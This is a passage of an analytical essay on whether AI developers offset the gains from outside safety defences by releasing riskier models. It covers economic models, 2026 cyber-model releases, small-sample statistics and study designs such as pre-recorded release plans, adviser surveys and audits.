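A simple economic model shows where an offset is likely. A developer chooses how much capability to deploy, C, after people outside the company have done an amount S of safety work. A new defence increases S. The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−C/S), which falls as the developer deploys more and rises with safety work. A disaster is worth 0 to the developer, and avoiding one is worth C + k, where k is the value of deploying nothing. The developer therefore maximises

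(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

A little more capability raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success at a rate of 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Upper limit on capability | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
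| 2 | None | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | None | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | None | 9 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.74 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the risk of a disaster from 39% to 53%. The risk would have fallen to 22% if the developer had kept C at 1, so the offset share is about 1.8. The developer had been cautious because it had something to lose, and the extra safety work made it worthwhile to take more risk. The offset share depends on k. It is exactly 1 if deploying nothing is as bad as a disaster (k = 0), and about 0.75 if deploying nothing is worse (k = −1).

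In the last row, something other than danger, such as a shortage of computing power, keeps capability at 3. More safety work can't increase capability, so the full benefit remains. We should therefore expect an offset where danger holds a release back, and little or none where a developer already sells everything it can build. A bank's scam filter probably won't change the release of a chatbot that anyone can use, but faster software patching might change the release of a hacking tool that a developer has limited to a few customers.

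Developers also respond to how well they believe a defence works. If the developer in the table wrongly thinks that safety work has risen from 2 to 4, it deploys 3 units of capability and the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 0.61 to 0.22. Researchers should therefore ask developers how well they think a defence works and compare their answers with how well it actually works.

Both the formula for survival and the idea that a developer loses everything in a disaster are convenient assumptions. Victims bear most of the losses from fraud, for example. A developer that never held back for fear of fraud won't become less cautious when banks improve their filters.

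### What competition adds

Competition gives developers another reason to give up a safety gain. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, explains that firms may trade a safety breakthrough for more performance to beat their competitors, which can wipe out the safety benefit. As in the single-developer case, this doesn't happen if firms are already at the limit of what they can build. The group considers an offset above 1 highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions in Trager's model. But the single-developer formula easily produces an offset above 1, so we can't determine from theory alone whether to expect a partial offset or a rise in harm.

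The kind of defence may matter as well. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is constant, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

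- **below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium
- **between the two:** racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria
- **above (1 − g)α:** keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium, and racing is not

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, the firms keep pace with safety and face no risk. A defence that cuts the hazard to 0.4 makes them race, and each then faces a 33% chance of disaster per unit of time. But if the defence also keeps improving, so that safety advances at 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms keep pace even at a hazard of 0.4. A one-off defence is therefore more likely to provoke a race than one that keeps improving. This theory applies to catastrophes that would ruin every firm, so it is of little use for studying scam filters.

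Rivalry may also influence developers much more strongly than danger does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that take 18 months to get through a critical period of AI development when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Most of the pressure to go that fast comes from the contest for commercial leadership. However, Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at an assumed speed, so the result illustrates how large the effect could be but doesn't measure it.

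Danger still slows companies down in Gan's model. At the assumed speed, a company is only just unwilling to wait another month, although waiting would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If a defence halved the hazard at every stage, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by only half as much, and the company would have reason to go even faster.

Other market changes could be mistaken for a response to a defence. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power could raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. Researchers should therefore record when competitors enter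 and when the price of computing changes.

Tests should also record who is ahead, because the evidence conflicts on whether being behind leads to more risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. But in a laboratory game, people who fell behind took more risk.

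The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

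Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum danger was 60% as when it was 90%. If developers behaved like this, a defence that cut the danger by a third wouldn't lead them to take more risk. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the effect was negligible, and a game between two individuals is a weak guide to how a company decides. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent did, which suggests that a study of release decisions should vary rivals' behaviour as well as the danger.

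### Why the releases of 2026 don't settle the question

Models with strong cyber abilities are a natural place to look for an offset, since developers visibly held back some releases in 2026 because of the danger. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In August, it restricted another model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to approved users (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In September, it prepared a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

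In November OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, opening it to all customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as testing a client's systems by attacking them. On the same day it gave the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a few of those customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the initial limit to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if malicious users got access to it.

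GPT-5.6 Cyber went from restricted access to the whole tier in about three months. Better outside defences might have made OpenAI more comfortable with this, but there are several other explanations. OpenAI now had a stronger model, so it had less reason to guard the old one. It could earn more by serving more customers, and rivals were competing for the same business. It had also added safeguards of its own for GPT-6 Cyber, including identity checks and closer monitoring.

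The government can also influence which models are released. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a directive, and was then allowed to return one of them to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If access to such a model widens after software companies speed up their patching, officials may have responded to the faster patching while the developer's willingness to release stayed the same. This would still be a behavioural offset if harm increased, but it would come from the officials' decisions rather than the developer's.

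Even the order of events is unclear, because the model helped to create the defence. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, and it reported flaws to the software's maintainers. This is an unusually direct case of policy endogeneity, since the defence improved because the developer had built the dangerous model. A researcher comparing releases before and after the patches would find a more dangerous model after them, even if the patches did not influence OpenAI's decision.

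The reports also disagree about whether all the flaws had been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had patched them all. NDTV reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, and that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers proposed patches for 304 critical findings. To find out whether OpenAI waited for the patches, a researcher would need the date of each fix and the date the company decided to release.

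Release policies could provide better evidence if they name outside defences. For example, a policy might allow wider access to a hacking model once software makers have patched a set share of the flaws it can find. That clause would show in advance how the developer intends to respond to the patching. Clauses about the developer's own safeguards, or about relaxing its rules when a rival releases something similar, would not show this. Since companies revise these policies, researchers should save a dated copy of each version and check whether a clause appeared before or after the defence.

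### Too few developers for an ordinary comparison

Even with good records, a study would have few companies to compare, because only a handful build the most capable models. Suppose a new tool helps banks recognise voices cloned with one company's system, but not those cloned with five other companies' systems. Independent raters score how much riskier each company's next release is than its last.

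| Developer | Change in risk score |
|---|---|
| A (affected by the tool) | +9 |
| B | +4 |
| C | +3 |
| D | +1 |
| E | 0 |
| F | −2 |

A's score rose by 7.8 more than the other five companies' scores did on average. A **permutation test** calculates how often a difference at least this large would appear if the tool had no effect and each of the six companies was equally likely to have been the affected one. The researcher treats each company in turn as the affected one and recalculates the difference. Only A gives 7.8 or more, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 17%. With six companies, this test cannot give a lower p-value, however much A's score rises.

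If the tool affected three of the six companies, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. That just reaches the usual 5% level, and only if the researcher predicted in advance that the scores would rise. If a large fall would also have counted as an effect, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/20, because swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction.

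Studying more releases from the same developers doesn't lower these limits. Thirty releases from six developers make each developer's average more precise, but the tool still affected one of the six.

If the tool's makers added one developer's voices every three months, randomising the order would help. Six companies can be ordered in 720 ways, so a strong and consistent response could give a p-value as low as 1/720. Attackers moving to the other voice systems would matter here only if that changed what developers release.

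Competition can still bias the comparison. If A releases a riskier product because of the tool, its rivals may release riskier products to keep up. If their risk rises half as much as A's, the comparison will show only half of the tool's effect on A. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so we shouldn't assume that companies without the tool will behave as they would have anyway.

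### Recording release plans before a defence arrives

There are at least four ways to learn more from a small number of companies:

| Design | Does it study real decisions? | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Release plans recorded in advance | Yes | Developers, and someone to hold the records |
| Experiments with invented scenarios | No | Staff who advise on releases |
| Comparison of risk areas in one company | Yes | One developer, or testers with access to its models |
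| Auditors' records | Yes | Auditors and the developers they inspect |

In the first of these designs, a developer writes down what it intends to release, to whom and when, and deposits the record with an outsider. Suppose it plans to restrict a biology model to 100 vetted laboratories for six months. Nationwide screening of DNA orders then begins, and the developer opens the model to everyone after three months. It had also planned to restrict a cyber model for six months over the same period, but restricted it for five. General haste therefore seems to account for one of the three months by which the biology model was early, and the screening may account for the other two.

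Release criteria are more informative than dates, which can slip because of engineering problems. The developer might record that it will sell a biology model widely only if expert testers get dangerous help in fewer than 5% of attempts. Raising that limit to 10% after the screening begins would show a decision to accept more risk much more clearly than an earlier launch would.

The developer has to record its release plan before anyone announces the defence. If it already knows that screening will start next year, the plan may include its response to the screening, and the researcher will find no change. The developer could also write an unusually permissive plan so that it later appears to have followed it. An outsider can check for this by comparing the plan with the developer's earlier releases.

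### Asking people who advise on releases

Researchers could also give invented cases to the staff who advise on releases. Each case describes a model, its test results and the state of outside defences, and asks whether the adviser would recommend restricted or wide access. Researchers randomly vary how many DNA orders companies screen and whether a rival has already released a similar model. These are invented results:

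| Advisers who recommend wide access | No rival has released | A rival has released |
|---|---|---|
| Weak screening | 20% | 45% |
| Strong screening | 30% | 50% |

To turn these percentages into an offset share, suppose wide access causes four times as much harm as restricted access. With no rival, expected harm under the old defences rises from 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, so m is about 1.19. If strong screening prevents half the harm, the offset share is 0.19. When a rival has already released, the share is 0.06, because many advisers would recommend wide access whatever the screening.

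By the earlier rule, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 256 answers in each group. Probably no single developer has that many people who advise on releases. But 64 advisers from several companies could each judge eight cases, four with weak screening and four with strong. Because each adviser sees both kinds, differences in advisers' general caution largely cancel out.

Advisers who notice that only the screening changes may guess the purpose and give the answer that makes their company look responsible. Varying the price, customers and test results as well would make the purpose less obvious. The larger weakness is that the cases are invented, so nobody loses a sale or a job because of the answers. The results could show whether advisers think defences are a reason to release more, but company leaders may overrule them.

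### Comparing risk areas inside one company

A defence often covers one kind of danger and not another. DNA screening, for example, makes it harder to misuse a model's biology skills but does nothing about hacking. Researchers can compare how a developer's restrictions change in the two areas. This comparison removes influences that affect the whole company, such as a new chief executive or a shortage of cash.

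Suppose testers send the same dangerous requests to each new model, with its safeguards on, and count how many it answers.

| Share of dangerous requests answered | Before the screening | After the screening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4% | 8% | +4 points (×2.0) |
| Hacking | 10% | 12% | +2 points (×1.2) |

If biology would otherwise have risen by 2 points, as hacking did, it would have reached 6%, so the developer's response multiplied the share by 8/6 = 1.33. If it would have risen by a fifth, it would have reached 4.8%, and the multiplier is 1.67. If harm is proportional to the share answered and the defence prevents half the harm, the offset share is 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, perhaps by checking which one described earlier models better.

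The developer might also move safety staff from biology to hacking because the screening has made biology less urgent. Hacking safeguards would then improve, and comparing the two areas would exaggerate how much the developer had relaxed its biology safeguards. Researchers should ask where the staff went, because the move could be a good use of them.

This design can't detect a response that affects the whole model. If screening leads the developer to launch three months earlier, the biology and hacking risks both arrive earlier, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. Researchers therefore also need release plans or auditors' records.

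### What auditors could record

Public records show the releases that went ahead, but not those that a company considered and rejected. Suppose a developer made two risky releases in the year before a defence was introduced and four in the year after. Its approval rate doubled if it considered ten each year, but didn't change if it considered ten in the first year and twenty in the second. An auditor inside the company could count the proposals. But with numbers this small, chance could easily produce a change from two in ten to four in ten, so auditors at several companies would have to record proposals in the same way so that their counts could be combined.

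Auditors may also see models that the company uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their progress until they deploy it. A defence might lead a developer to build a more dangerous model months before it releases anything, so a study of public releases would date the response too late.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. The audits could still supply useful data if auditors keep each release proposal, its test results, the decision and the stated reasons. The reasons are the least reliable of these records, because a company that wanted the revenue may cite better defences as a justification.

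Insurers could hold similar records. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can reduce harm despite moral hazard by monitoring their customers and refusing to cover those who take too few precautions. He notes that insurers often find a firm's care harder to assess than its exposure. For example, a record that counts only releases would miss a developer that responds to a defence by testing less.

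### Risks that nobody monitors

Banks are a real example of institutions that looked safer on the measures regulators watched while taking more risk elsewhere. During the financial crisis, the American government offered banks capital under a programme that eventually invested $205 billion. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks whose applications the government approved with similar banks it rejected, before and after the decisions.

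Regulators watch the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, since capital absorbs losses. At approved banks this ratio rose by 13.6% relative to the others. But their risk of default, estimated from how much their earnings varied and how much capital they had, rose by 21.4%. They didn't lend significantly more, so counting loans would have missed the added risk. They approved more mortgages for people borrowing a lot relative to their income, and they moved money from government bonds into riskier securities. Most of the change was within broad classes of assets, and the capital ratios don't reflect differences in risk between loans in the same class.

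Approved banks that never received the money increased their risk by a similar amount. This suggests they were responding to a sign that the government would rescue them, which is closer to moral hazard than to feeling safer because of extra capital. The government didn't choose banks at random, and it may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura addressed this by matching similar banks and using banks' connections to politicians on the relevant committees as an instrument, and got similar results. The published version, *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), reaches the same conclusion.

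A developer could respond to a defence in a similar way. Suppose its models cause 60 units of harm through hacking, which auditors test for, and 40 through fraud, which they don't. Faster patching cuts the harm from hacking to 30, which would bring the total down to 70. The developer keeps its hacking safeguards because auditors check them, but it spends less on preventing fraud, and the harm from fraud rises to 60. Total harm is then 90, so the extra fraud has offset two-thirds of the 30-unit reduction. The audit misses this offset because it covers only hacking.

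Researchers therefore need to measure dangers that the developer doesn't expect anyone to check. Auditors could repeat a fixed set of tests on every model, so that the results are comparable over time, and add tests on randomly chosen subjects that they reveal only afterwards. If scores stay level on the fixed tests but worsen on the random ones once a defence is in place, the developer has probably become less careful about dangers it didn't expect auditors to test.
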